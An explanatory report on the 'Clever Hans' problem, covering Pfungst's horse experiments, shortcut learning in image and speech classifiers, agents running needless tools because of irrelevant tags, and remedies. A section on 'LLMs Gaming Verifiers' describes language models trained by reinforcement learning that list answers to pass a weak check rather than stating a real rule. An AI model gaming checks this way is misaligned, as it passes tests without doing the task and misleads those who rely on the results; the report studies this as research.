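# The "dog playing poker" problem: how AI output can look competent without a grasp of the task

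## The poker-playing dog, Clever Hans and the terms needed

The "dog playing poker" problem is an informal name for a difficulty in judging artificial intelligence. An AI system may give a right answer because it has worked out what the question asks, or because it has picked up on something that happens to accompany right answers. The two can look the same from outside, and the difference tends to appear only when circumstances change. Psychologists encountered this difficulty in animals long before it arose with computers, and the best-documented case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin.

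The name recalls a joke. In the version on Crosswalk's animal humour page *Poker Tail?* (2002), a man in a hotel passes three men and a dog playing cards and remarks that the dog is very smart. One of the players, annoyed, answers that the dog is not so smart, because he wags his tail every time he gets a good hand.

The dog in the joke can play poker. His tail gives him away because he can tell a good hand from a bad one, and all he lacks is a poker face. A better illustration of the problem is a dog who bets well only because somebody who can see the cards signals to him, perhaps by coughing or shifting in a chair. He raises on strong hands and folds weak ones, and over an evening he may win as much as a dog who knows the game. But he doesn't need to know a flush from a pair to do this, and he plays badly once the signaller leaves the room.

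Something close to this second dog may have existed. Around 1840, a French revenue official named Léonard owned two hunting dogs that reportedly played dominoes against anyone who challenged them. In *Clever Hans*, the German psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) reviewed the written accounts and concluded that the dogs were probably taking signals from their master, who by one account sat in on the game. Pfungst never saw the dogs, so this is conjecture, and his evidence about the horse is much better.

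### What Hans appeared to do

Hans was a Russian trotting horse. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher in his sixties. Von Osten taught Hans for four years in the courtyard of a Berlin apartment house, using wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. By the summer of 1904 he was showing the results there for free every day at about noon. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, nodding or shaking his head, or walking up to the object the questioner had named. He was given bread or carrots for right answers.

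Hans could answer many kinds of questions. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, meaning nine tenths. He gave the factors of 28. He told the time from a watch, spelled German words by tapping the row and column of each letter on von Osten's chart, and indicated which note to drop from a discord to make it pleasant. If told that the eighth of a month fell on a Tuesday, he could give the date of the following Friday. When he made a mistake and someone asked how many units he was off by, he could nearly always correct it. Experienced educators placed him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

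Hans answered other people's questions even when von Osten was away, which weakened the widespread suspicion of fraud. People who suspected it had pointed to von Osten's slouch hat, or to the hand he put in the pocket with the carrots. One of these other questioners, the zoologist and African traveller Schillings, arrived a sceptic in July, got correct answers himself, and became a believer.

In September 1904 thirteen men met to determine whether von Osten was using tricks. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the zoological garden, a veterinarian, a sensory physiologist and Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute in Berlin. While von Osten put his questions, different members watched his head, his eyes and each hand, and Busch, who knew the tricks animal trainers used, watched the whole man. Nobody saw a signal. Their report of 12 September ruled out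 intentional signs, added that unintentional signs of any familiar kind were "likewise excluded", and recommended a serious investigation. It did not conclude that Hans could think, though many newspaper readers believed it had.

One of the commission's tests came close to the right design. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who had not heard the number, came in and asked for some arithmetic on it. In five such tests Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. This is hard to explain if Hans could calculate, but also if he depended on his questioner, since von Osten did not know the number. Pfungst later suggested that Hans had been responding to someone else present who still had the number in mind, though he declined to give a definite judgment.

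Gullibility does not explain all of this. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf says that he had considered involuntary signals. He reasonably but wrongly expected them to be a faint whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had missed. Von Osten also seems to have been sincere. When Hans first failed badly in a controlled test, von Osten flew into a rage at the horse, but by the next day he believed in him as firmly as before. Even after Stumpf had published the explanation, visitors who knew which movements to look for watched closely and left saying there was no truth in it.

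### How Pfungst tested the horse

Pfungst, who worked under Stumpf at the institute, ran the experiments between 13 October and 29 November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test reading, for example, an assistant held up a card with a numeral on it so that only the horse could see it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

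| What Hans had to do | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
| Say which placard bore a given word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | none | all |

Pfungst mixed trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so that the horse's fatigue or mood could not explain the failures. When von Osten himself asked about a card he could not see, Hans tapped 14 for an 8, then tapped 8 for the same card once von Osten knew the number.

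Pfungst reported that Hans answered 90 to 100 per cent of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10 per cent when the questioner did not. Some results with uninformed questioners were higher. In a small memory test Hans got 2 of 10 right, although one of those answers was three, a number he tapped in reply to all sorts of questions. In a calendar test he got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know the weekdays of exactly those four dates. Pfungst concluded that nobody nearby, including the questioner, may know the answer during a test.

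So Hans needed something from the people around him, and Pfungst next tried to find out which sense he used to get it. He fitted Hans with blinkers 15 centimetres square and had the questioner stand to one side. Hans was right in two of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 where he could. In the remaining 11, Hans strained so hard to look round that Pfungst could not tell what he had seen, and he was right 18 per cent of the time.

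An earlier round with smaller blinkers shows how easily this test could have misled people. In that round, 39 of the 108 trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight. Counted that way, Hans was right a little over half the time when "blind", and one would conclude that he could manage without seeing anyone.

The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people lean forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, which was Hans's cue to start tapping. When the taps reached the number the questioner expected, the questioner's tension broke and their head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped and drew back his foot. Pfungst first noticed the jerk in von Osten, in whom it was smallest, and only later realised that he had been making it himself. He estimated the horse's reaction time at about 0.3 seconds.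 The stopwatch timings behind that estimate were less clean for von Osten than for the other questioners, and on their own would leave some room for doubt.

Pfungst removed the doubt by producing wrong answers at will. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort went the same way. In 29 of 30 trials, Hans started tapping without a question, merely because Pfungst had lowered his head. Hans also became less accurate with distance, as one would expect if he was watching for a small movement. He responded accurately to the jerk at up to three and a half metres, about a third of the time between four and four and a half metres, and never beyond that. Von Osten, the questioner in most of these trials, thought they tested hearing.

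Pfungst then took the horse's role. In the laboratory he asked 25 people, one at a time, to stand beside him and concentrate on a number. He tapped with his right hand and stopped when he thought he saw a final signal. All but two made the involuntary head movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking at. In another series he guessed whether people were thinking "up", "down", "yes", "no" and the like, and averaged 73 per cent correct over 350 trials with twelve subjects. Those he told about the movements found them very hard to suppress. This bears on the question of fraud, because even an honest questioner would have given the signals.

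### What the horse had learnt instead

Hans could not count, read or calculate, but he had learnt to watch people for a movement so small that trained observers missed it. He could keep watching through a long series of taps, even with people he hardly knew. As far as Pfungst could tell, nobody had taught him this on purpose. Von Osten rewarded right answers, and Hans could get them by attending to the questioner's posture, so he learnt to do that instead of arithmetic.

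Hans's mistakes fit this account better than the idea that he could do arithmetic. The number one was among the hardest answers to get from him, harder than a sum in fractions with a convenient result, because a questioner who has only just begun to concentrate is slow to relax, so the jerk comes late. When Hans had to fetch a coloured cloth from a row, he went where the questioner's head and body were pointing. In 73 per cent of the 63 errors he made in such tests with von Osten, he brought the cloth right next to the correct one, whatever its colour. Von Osten knew about the trouble with the number one but thought it unimportant, and he blamed other failures on the horse's moods and stubbornness.

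Several things that spectators read as signs of thought were also responses to the questioner's movements. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if he knew he had a long way to go, but he was responding to questioners leaning further forward for large numbers. Sometimes he seemed to hesitate and reconsider a last tap, which happened when the questioner's head jerk came slightly late. Sometimes he finished with an energetic stamp of the left foot, which spectators took as a sign that he was certain. Pfungst found that this extra stamp came when the questioner had jerked his head but not yet straightened up.

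Watching more ordinary performances could not have shown whether Hans was calculating or responding to his questioner. Thousands of people had seen him over many months, but every success with an informed questioner beside him fit both explanations equally well. The explanations make different predictions only when the questioner doesn't know the answer, is hidden, is too far away or deliberately misleads the horse. Pfungst's results are limited because von Osten withdrew Hans before some series of tests were complete, and Pfungst himself warned against drawing conclusions about all animals from one domesticated horse. But for the feats he tested, I don't see how the figures could be consistent with Hans doing the sums.

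### Terms

A few terms help apply the case to machines. The *task* is what the evaluator intends the system to do, not whatever earns a good score. Von Osten intended Hans to do arithmetic, but Hans earned a carrot by stopping at the right tap. A *cue* is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the cases seen so far but is not part of the task. Here, the cue was the upward jerk of the questioner's head. A *shortcut* is a way of answering that relies on a cue and fails when the cue is absent or misleading. A shortcut can take considerable skill, as it did with Hans. Researchers speak of a *Clever Hans effect* when people mistake good performance that comes from a cue for the ability they meant to test.

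*Grasp* is harder to define, but in this report a system grasps a task if its answer depends on the features that make the answer right, and continues to do so when other features change. For three plus four, the features that matter are the two numbers and the operation, not the questioner's posture or the light in the courtyard. Hans's answer followed the posture and ignored the numbers, so he did not grasp addition. A claim about grasp in this sense concerns one system and one task, and a test can support or undermine it. The definition leaves aside what philosophers have meant by understanding. It also allows for degrees, since an answer may depend partly on the right features and partly on a cue.

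A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A *distribution* is the population of cases from which training or test examples are drawn. Von Osten's demonstrations came from a narrow distribution, in which the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, usually within half a metre. The cue and the right answer nearly always went together in these cases, so Hans would have scored roughly 90 per cent on a benchmark made from them. He scored 8 per cent on cards that only he could see, which belong to a different distribution.

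### How a language model produces text

Today the problem arises most often with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, using the natural logarithm, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one hundredth. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. In later stages developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems where a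 program can check the result. To produce text, the model computes probabilities for the token that follows the user's words, and the software picks one, often by a weighted random draw. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

TechTalks' 2023 opinion piece *A dog, a horse, and a GPT large language model* compares language models to Clever Hans. It argues that, because the models predict each word from the preceding ones, the simplest explanation of their apparent reasoning is that they paraphrase patterns from their training text. On this view, anyone who claims more for them has to show that word patterns are not enough to explain what they do. A reader commented that predicting the next word well may itself require something like a model of what the words are about. The author replied that the evidence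 so far did not require such abilities, though he had not proved them absent.

The description of training cannot settle whether a model grasps its task, though people can reasonably disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The description specifies what training rewards, not how the finished model arrives at its answers. Von Osten likewise gave Hans carrots for right answers, however Hans had reached them. A model can lower its penalty on the text "7 × 8 =" by multiplying or by having stored that string with its ending, and the penalty is the same if both methods give 56 the same probability.

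## How a system comes to rely on a cue

An AI system can learn to rely on a cue during training, much as Hans did. Whether it does depends mostly on how well the cue and the task-relevant feature each predict the answer in the training examples, and on how easily the system can extract each one.

### What the error measure rewards

Consider a system that sorts chest X-rays into those with pneumonia and those without. For each training image it computes a probability for each label. Call the probability that it gave to the correct label p₁ for the first image, p₂ for the second, and so on up to pₙ. The average loss is then

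L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

This is the same penalty that language models incur for each token, averaged over the examples and measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A system that always gives each of the two labels a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 nats, and one that is always certain and right has a loss of zero. How far a training step shifts a parameter depends on how much a small change in that parameter would affect L.

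The formula contains only the probabilities of the correct labels. No term in it distinguishes pixels that show lung tissue from pixels that show a hospital's lettering in the corner. If both predict the label equally well, relying on either gives the same value of L.

Researchers usually call the link between a cue and a label a *spurious correlation*. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the subject, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that these correlations are considered spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. A training set from a single source gives no sign of which correlations will change, so people have to learn that from elsewhere.

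### An example with two signals

Suppose a system must choose between two equally common labels using two signals, a cue and a task-relevant feature. The cue matches the correct label in 95 per cent of cases. The system's reading of the feature matches it in 85 per cent, because images can be blurred or misread even if the feature itself fully determines the label. Suppose also that the two signals are independent given the label, so the system is no more or less likely to misread the feature when the cue is misleading.

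A system that uses only the cue minimises its average loss by assigning a probability of 0.95 to the label the cue indicates. That loss is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20 nats. The same calculation for the task-relevant feature gives about 0.42 nats. If the system can use only one of them, training strongly favours the cue.

Even an ideal learner that uses both signals follows the cue whenever the two conflict. By Bayes' rule, the cue multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the feature multiplies the odds of its label by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. When they indicate different labels, the odds are therefore about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the cue's label. Using the feature as well lowers the loss further, to about 0.14 nats, because it affects how sure the learner should be, but it never changes the learner's answer.

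In 10,000 such cases the signals conflict in 1,850, and the cue is right in 1,425 of those. The ideal learner therefore gives the same answers as a system that sees only the cue, and gets 95 per cent right. If the cue then matches the label only half the time, as it might at a different hospital, the learner still follows it. It scores 50 per cent, no better than chance, even though it still has access to a feature that would have given 85 per cent on its own.

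The average also obscures how uneven the learner's accuracy was from the start. The learner is right whenever the cue matches the label and wrong whenever it doesn't, so its 95 per cent is an average of 100 and 0, weighted by how common the two groups are. One standard measure of reliance on a cue is therefore the gap between the loss in the worst group and the loss overall. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this measure as its starting point.

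If new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, following the cue is the best policy available. A doctor who knew that one clinic saw far more pneumonia than another would also take that into account. The policy fails only when judged against the intended task of recognising the condition wherever it occurs. The training examples don't specify that task, because they are consistent with both recognising the condition and following the cue.

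More examples from the same source would not help in this case. A billion examples would give the learner a more precise estimate of the 95 and 85 per cent figures than a thousand would, but the comparison would come out the same way. The cue would mislead in more cases, but it would still help in 19 cases for every one in which it misled.

The system would stop relying on the cue if it could read the task-relevant feature correctly 97 per cent of the time. That feature would then carry odds of about 32 and outweigh the cue whenever the two disagreed, so a more capable system may drop a cue that a weaker one relied on. Alternatively, developers could collect examples in which the cue matched the label only half the time. The cue would then carry odds of 1, so the system would ignore it and score 85 per cent on both old and new cases. That is ten points lower than before on the old cases,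 so a developer who judged by those cases would reject the better system.

### Why simple features come first

A neural network learns in small steps, and the early steps favour cues that are easy to detect, whereas an ideal learner would weigh all its evidence at once.

In the two-signal example, suppose the system computes a score by adding the two signals, each multiplied by a weight, and both weights start at zero. The first push on each weight is half the difference between that signal's share of matches and its share of mismatches, or 0.45 for the cue and 0.35 for the feature. This puts the cue slightly ahead, but a later effect matters more. Once the cue alone has reached its best weight, most examples already have a low loss, so the push on the other weight has dropped from 0.35 to about 0.07. The system then learns the task-relevant feature at about a fifth of the original pace.

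In a real network the head start is probably much larger. The overall brightness of an image is roughly a sum of its pixels, so a network can pick it up almost at once. It can detect the shape of a shadow on a lung only after several layers of parameters have adjusted to one another. Until then, its estimate of the shape matches the label barely more than half the time, so training does almost nothing to increase its reliance on the shape.

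This mechanism is only a sketch, and one cannot tell from a finished network in what order it learned. But finished networks do show the preference the mechanism predicts. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on deliberately skewed data. Their simplest dataset, Squares, contains images of a small red square on a plain background, and the task is to say whether the square is dark or bright. In one version, the brightness of the background also indicated the answer in 98 per cent of the training images.

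Relying on the cue is harder to justify in Squares than in the two-signal example. The researchers had added only mild noise, so the square was an almost perfect guide and an ideal learner would have followed it, but the network followed the background. It got 97.5 per cent right on validation images with the same skew as the training images, and 51.1 per cent on test images in which all four combinations of square and background were equally common. On the worst combination it got 1.8 per cent.

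Of the 800 training images, 16 had a background that pointed to the wrong answer, eight for each class. The network got all 16 right during training but nearly all new images of the same kind wrong, so it had evidently memorised the 16. After that, they produced almost no error, so nothing pushed the network towards using the square.

A larger sample from the same source may still help if the system could in principle read the relevant feature better than the cue, because a network cannot so easily memorise thousands of exceptions. Delzer and Bender note that two well-known remedies worked well in earlier work with several hundred exceptions per group. In the two-signal example, no number of exceptions would be enough, because the feature is a weaker guide than the cue.

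The cue's simplicity also seems to matter. In another of their datasets, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the cue was the person's sex, which a network has to infer from features such as beards, chins and make-up. With the same 98 per cent skew, the average accuracy over the four groups was 72.7 per cent, and accuracy in the worst group was 38.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender attribute the milder failure to the complexity of the cue, but the task changed too, so the cue may not explain all of the difference.

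A larger model trained on more varied data may still rely on irrelevant cues. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) cite studies showing that large pre-trained pathology models encode differences between scanners and in how laboratories prepare tissue, which makes diagnosis worse.

### From tanks to X-rays

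The most popular illustration of this is a poorly documented story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs and discovered that it had learnt to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website Gwern.net, collects versions going back to 1992. They differ in almost every detail, including what the network detected (the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory had developed the film) and what it was meant to do (find camouflaged tanks, tell American tanks from Russian ones, or tell real tanks from plywood). None leads to a primary source. The investigation concludes that the story probably grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. He was asking about a network whose developers had in fact prepared their photographs to avoid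 the problem.

The same investigation corrects another popular story, about a network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers deliberately trained that network badly to see whether people would notice.

Medical imaging provides better evidence. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. They trained a network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its performance by the *AUC*, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen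 patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885, but even 0.885 is below 0.931.

Zech and colleagues then tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. When they tested the jointly trained network on one hospital at a time, so that differences between hospitals could not help it rank patients, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The network could certainly have recognised the hospital from the image, because a separate network trained to do so correctly identified more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each of these two hospitals. That network relied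 partly on the labels that mark left and right on the film, but many other regions of the image also contributed.

The hospitals also differed in other ways, including the age of their patients, so the strongest part of the study is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only the strength of the cue. They drew cohorts with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. A network trained on cohorts with the same rate at both hospitals did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals. A network trained with roughly ten times the rate at one hospital as at the other scored higher than the balanced one on new images from those two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana, as in the two-signal example.

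The pneumonia network probably relied partly on signs of disease, although later summaries, including Delzer and Bender's, tend to say that it relied on hospital markers rather than on the lungs. Among patients at Mount Sinai, identifying the hospital could not have helped the network, and it still sorted them much better than chance. Some of that accuracy may have come from other cues, since networks could also identify which department an X-ray came from.

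Later studies found the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained to detect COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected images from a single region to be safer, but found a similar drop. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists further cases, such as networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Doctors insert the drain as a treatment, so these networks find patients who have already been diagnosed.

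*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a network that Hill and colleagues trained to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, presumably because the images reflected something that accompanied the habit, such as the clinic, the equipment or the patient's age. The article takes this as a sign that the model had no real understanding, but a person who fully understood knees might have used the same cue. A safer conclusion is that successful prediction is poor evidence that the relevant part of the image contains the answer.

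### Silence in speech recordings

Researchers have also trained systems to diagnose illnesses from speech. Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease in one collection of recordings with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, using only the silent parts. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) followed up this result by examining five widely used collections for cues.

Jouaiti and Ma used software to find the stretches without speech, joined them together, and trained a classifier on them. They also trained classifiers on the full recordings and on just the first second of each, which often contained no speech by the patient. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. They repeated the comparison with three ways of turning sound into numbers: a large set of acoustic measurements, a small set, and the internal values of a pre-trained speech model. The table gives the weighted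 F1 score for silence first and for the full recording second. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Collection and condition | Large acoustic set | Small acoustic set | Speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired articulation) | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
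| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.52 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 0.74 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence frequently matched or beat full speech. In the TORGO collection, silence did better every time. The most influential measurements there concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But when the researchers evened out the loudness, silence still scored 0.92, so loudness was not the only cue. However, TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them covers only three people.

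The depression result is weaker than it looks. About 76 per cent of the participants in that collection were not depressed, so a system that answered "not depressed" every time would score about 0.66. The classifier may have done as well on silence as on speech mainly because it could learn little from either.

Neurovoz is more informative because it has 112 speakers, about half of them with Parkinson's. With both sets of acoustic measurements, the scores for silence were within 0.01 of those for the full recordings. When the researchers filtered out background noise, the scores for silence fell to 0.54 and 0.48, which suggests that the noise carried much of the information. Yet according to the collection's protocol, everyone was recorded in the same surroundings with the same equipment. In the other Parkinson's collection, silence scored clearly lower than speech.

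The fifth collection contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. Jouaiti and Ma instead used the classifier to predict where each recording was made, and it scored up to 0.89 from silence. A classifier can therefore detect the recording site from silence, and the site would become a cue in any collection where patients and healthy volunteers were recorded in different places.

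Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that none of this identifies the cue. Part of the cue might even be legitimate, since dysarthria affects breathing and a breath between words could end up in the "silence".

### Tags that trigger a tool

The systems described so far learnt from labelled examples. Developers train many recent language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, takes the place of the label, but a model can still earn a high reward by relying on a cue without grasping the task.

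Yang and colleagues studied this in *agents*, language models that can take actions such as running a web search or executing code. They trained agents on 500 factual questions, for which a search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. They rewarded the agents only for correct final answers. In some training runs they added an irrelevant tag, such as an invented web index number, to every factual question. They then put the same tag on mathematics problems and counted how often the agent ran a search.

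On a set of school-level word problems, an agent trained with the index tag searched the web in 40.1 per cent of cases when the tag was present and 0.9 per cent when it was absent, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems, the difference was 19.9 points. A tag that read only "reference" produced differences of 20.1 and 7.7 points respectively. An agent trained on untagged questions showed differences of less than two points.

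These searches often did little harm. The agent solved 83.0 per cent of the word problems with the index tag and 84.4 per cent without it. It could look something up, ignore the result, solve the problem anyway and still receive its full reward. The harm was greater in another run, where the tag was an instruction about how to mark the final answer. Accuracy in that run was 81.6 per cent with the tag and 93.4 per cent without it.

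The reverse experiment mostly failed. When Yang and colleagues put tags that suggested programming on the mathematics problems, the agents did not learn to run needless code on factual questions nearly as much, probably because they had little success to associate with the tag. During training, their accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 per cent, while their accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to about 75 per cent. Putting tags that suggested searching on the mathematics problems also had no effect.

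The tag's meaning also mattered. Programming tags on the factual questions, where the agent was learning well, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. So the agent came to rely on a tag when it was getting better at using a tool and the tag was already related to that tool. This suggests that an agent may become more prone to relying on such cues as it becomes more competent, although the evidence comes from one artificial set-up with two tools.

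Yang and colleagues then changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary for the question. The agent earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for each unnecessary call. The difference between tagged and untagged problems dropped to 0.3 percentage points or less, and accuracy did not fall. This works because the judge supplies information that the original reward lacked.

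### Answers that pass the check

In the tool experiments, the final answers were mostly fine but the steps were wrong. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, examined tasks in which the answer itself can lack substance and still earn the reward.

Each task describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a general rule that explains the directions. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also list the answers, such as "train 0 goes east", without giving a general rule. A program accepts both kinds of output if it only checks that they give the right direction for the trains in the task.

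Helff and colleagues wrote a second check that distinguishes the rule from the list. It renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties the same, and applies the model's output to this equivalent problem. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the names as its cue and no train is called train 0 any more.

Several existing models produced such lists. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model in the study, did so in 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and GPT-5 did so in one. Some lists were written as general rules, but their conditions named individual cars. GPT-5 mini produced no lists at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and more than 80 across the 1,000 tasks at its highest, so more computation did not eliminate the problem. Models that had not had this kind of reinforcement learning never produced such lists.

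That last comparison is suggestive at best. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which also differ in many other ways. Two openly documented models that did go through such training, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, also produced no lists. Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, produced 13.

Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in the same way for about 500 steps, except that they rewarded one copy using the simple check and the other using the check with renamed trains. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the simple check then kept climbing while its score on the renamed problems levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.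 Since the runs differed only in the check, the check caused the shortcut. As Helff and colleagues say, it is still open whether this holds for larger models or for tasks other than these logic puzzles.

It is less clear what the lists show about the models' abilities. Helff and colleagues see them as exploitation of a weak check, not as a failure to understand. At its highest setting, GPT-5 mini found a real rule in 44 per cent of the hardest tasks, so it could sometimes do them. But when it wrote a list, the output alone is not enough to tell whether it could have found the rule for that problem.

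### Remedies and their limits

Renaming the trains and judging the tool calls both added information that the original reward lacked. Fixes for image classifiers also add missing information, and they differ mainly in what someone has to know beforehand.

The most direct remedy is balanced data, in which the cue appears equally often with each label and so does not help predict it. Developers who cannot collect new data can change how they train on the data they have. *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the last layer of the network, using an equal number of examples from each combination of label and cue. It assumes that the network has already learnt to extract the right feature but gives it too little weight. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, trains the network to reduce the loss on the combinations where it is highest, instead of the average loss. Both methods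 require labels for the cue, so developers must already know what the cue is and which images contain it.

Counterexamples can get round this. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method from Bender and colleagues, a generator alters a training image as little as it can until the classifier changes its answer. Suppose it turns a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man, and the classifier switches to "not blond". The hair hasn't changed, so the classifier must have been responding to the person's sex. A human expert labels the altered picture "blond", and it goes into the training set, where it helps fill the rare group. The expert only has to recognise blond hair and doesn't need to have suspected the cue in advance. *RoentMod* applies a related idea to chest X-rays. It added signs of one disease to images of healthy chests and showed that existing models raised their estimates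 for other diseases as well.

Delzer and Bender compared these remedies under hard but realistic conditions, with 800 training images for most of the datasets and only eight in each rare group. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the four groups. Reweighting and Group DRO used correct labels for the cue.

| Task and cue | Before | Reweighting | Group DRO | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
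| Brightness of square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; darkness of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint, skewed in both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| The same, skewed in one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

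Counterexamples had the highest average in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tried. They did not help in one of the cancer settings, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Bender helped to develop the method, and the "expert" in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data. A busy pathologist might do less well, or refuse to look at several thousand altered images.

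Reweighting did poorly partly because the network had usually memorised the rare examples before retraining began, so it had almost no error on them and the procedure had little to correct. The method's inventors recommend using examples that the network has never seen. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, and they say that this probably made the method look worse than it is. On the follicle images, where the retraining set had 93 examples per group instead of eight, reweighting gained ten points.

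Obtaining labels for the cue was a serious obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried a tool called SpRAy, which groups images by which parts influenced the network. It worked consistently only for the squares. For the smiling faces, only 20 per cent of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For the blond faces, it produced no usable labels and often sorted the pictures by background colour, apparently another unplanned cue.

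The last difficulty is knowing whether a remedy has worked. The validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a system, had the same skew as the training images and included just two from each rare group. With two images, accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so a single image classified correctly by chance can decide which version looks best. Delzer and Bender could measure the true effect because they had kept large test sets with enough of the rare cases. A hospital with a few hundred scans would often lack such a set.

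## How a benchmark score hides the cue

Developers usually collect a set of examples, put some aside as a *held-out test set*, train the system on the rest, and score it on the ones they put aside. This catches a system that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers do not help with new ones, but it does not catch a system that relies on a cue. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the cue accompanies the right answer about as often in both.

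In the two-signal example, the learner that follows the cue would score 95 per cent on held-out cases, the same as one that ignored the cue and read the task-relevant feature correctly 95 per cent of the time. Testing the pneumonia network on held-out images from its own two hospitals likewise did not reveal that it would perform worse in Indiana.

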